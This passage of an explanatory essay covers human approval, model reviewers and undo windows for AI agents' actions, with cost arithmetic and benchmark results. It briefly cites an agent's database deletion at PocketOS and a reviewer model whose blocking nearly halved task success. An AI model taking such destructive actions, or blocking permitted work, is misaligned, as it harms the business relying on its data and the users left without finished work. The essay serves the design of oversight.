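Requiring approval makes the most sense when an action is rare and could do a lot of damage. A person at PocketOS could have rejected the deletion in less than a minute, but it went ahead and led to more than a day of disruption. People also often know things the agent doesn't, such as which database the business depends on. In the theory of asking for help, agents ask when a situation is unfamiliar. Approval rules usually depend on the type of action instead, so they apply even when the agent is confident and wrong.

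The most obvious drawback of having a person check an agent's actions is delay. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and each check takes 30 seconds, checking everything takes 100 minutes a day. An agent that works at night may also have to wait until morning. If only one action in 50 needs approval, the checks take two minutes a day.

Frequent requests can also teach people to click "approve" without reading. The share of fatal steps that approval prevents is

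(share that the system sends for approval) × (share of those that the reviewer rejects).

Asking for approval less often can prevent more damage, provided that the system rarely mistakes a fatal action for a harmless one. Suppose, for illustration, that a system asks about every action, and its tired reviewer catches only 20 per cent of the fatal ones. If the system asks only about actions it classifies as irreversible, it might miss 10 per cent of the fatal ones. But if the reviewer reads these few requests carefully and rejects 80 per cent of the fatal actions among them, approval prevents 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, of all fatal actions.

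That classification is difficult to get right. Kang and colleagues rely on hand-written labels. Their program also does not simulate the actions that should undo a step, so those actions may fail when someone needs them. Another version of the program asks the user instead of refusing. It looks for words of consent in the user's recent messages and asks "Do you confirm?" if it finds none. This search could mistake a "yes" to an earlier question for consent to a deletion.

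Having a second model review actions instead of a person removes the wait but can block too many actions. In the AgentRewind experiments, a small model reviewed every action and rejected those it considered unsafe. The program also blocked an action if the reviewer's answer was unreadable. These checks nearly halved the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 solved but made little difference with GPT-5.4 mini. The experiment did not measure how much damage the reviewer prevented.

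### When an error comes to light too late

Most methods of undoing an error work only for a limited time. If an agent schedules a deletion with a 48-hour delay at 5 p.m. on Friday and nobody checks until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours have passed and the delay is over. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on its Core plan can restore their production database to any point in the past seven days. If an agent damages a report that people read once a month, the damage can easily go unnoticed for more than a week.

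Even within the time limit, waiting makes recovery harder. Suppose an agent deletes some customer records from an online shop that takes 40 orders an hour, and the owner notices six hours later. Restoring the whole database to the moment before the error would also remove 240 valid orders. A better fix is to open the old version separately, as Neon's branches allow, and copy back only the missing records. Recovery is harder still if other programs have used the damaged data in the meantime. If the agent had changed prices instead, for example, the owner would have to check every later order, and some customers would already have paid the wrong amount.

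Language models are also somewhat worse at repairing older errors. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) gave models plans that contained errors and scored how well they diagnosed and corrected them. In the easier cases, the error came from the most recent round of work, while in the harder ones, errors had spread over several rounds or new ones had appeared as well. All 17 model configurations scored lower on the harder cases, by 1 to 7 points out of 100. GPT-4o fell from 51 to 45, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 69 to 67. The test used simulated tools, so it measured how well the models revised their plans, not whether they could have reversed real damage.
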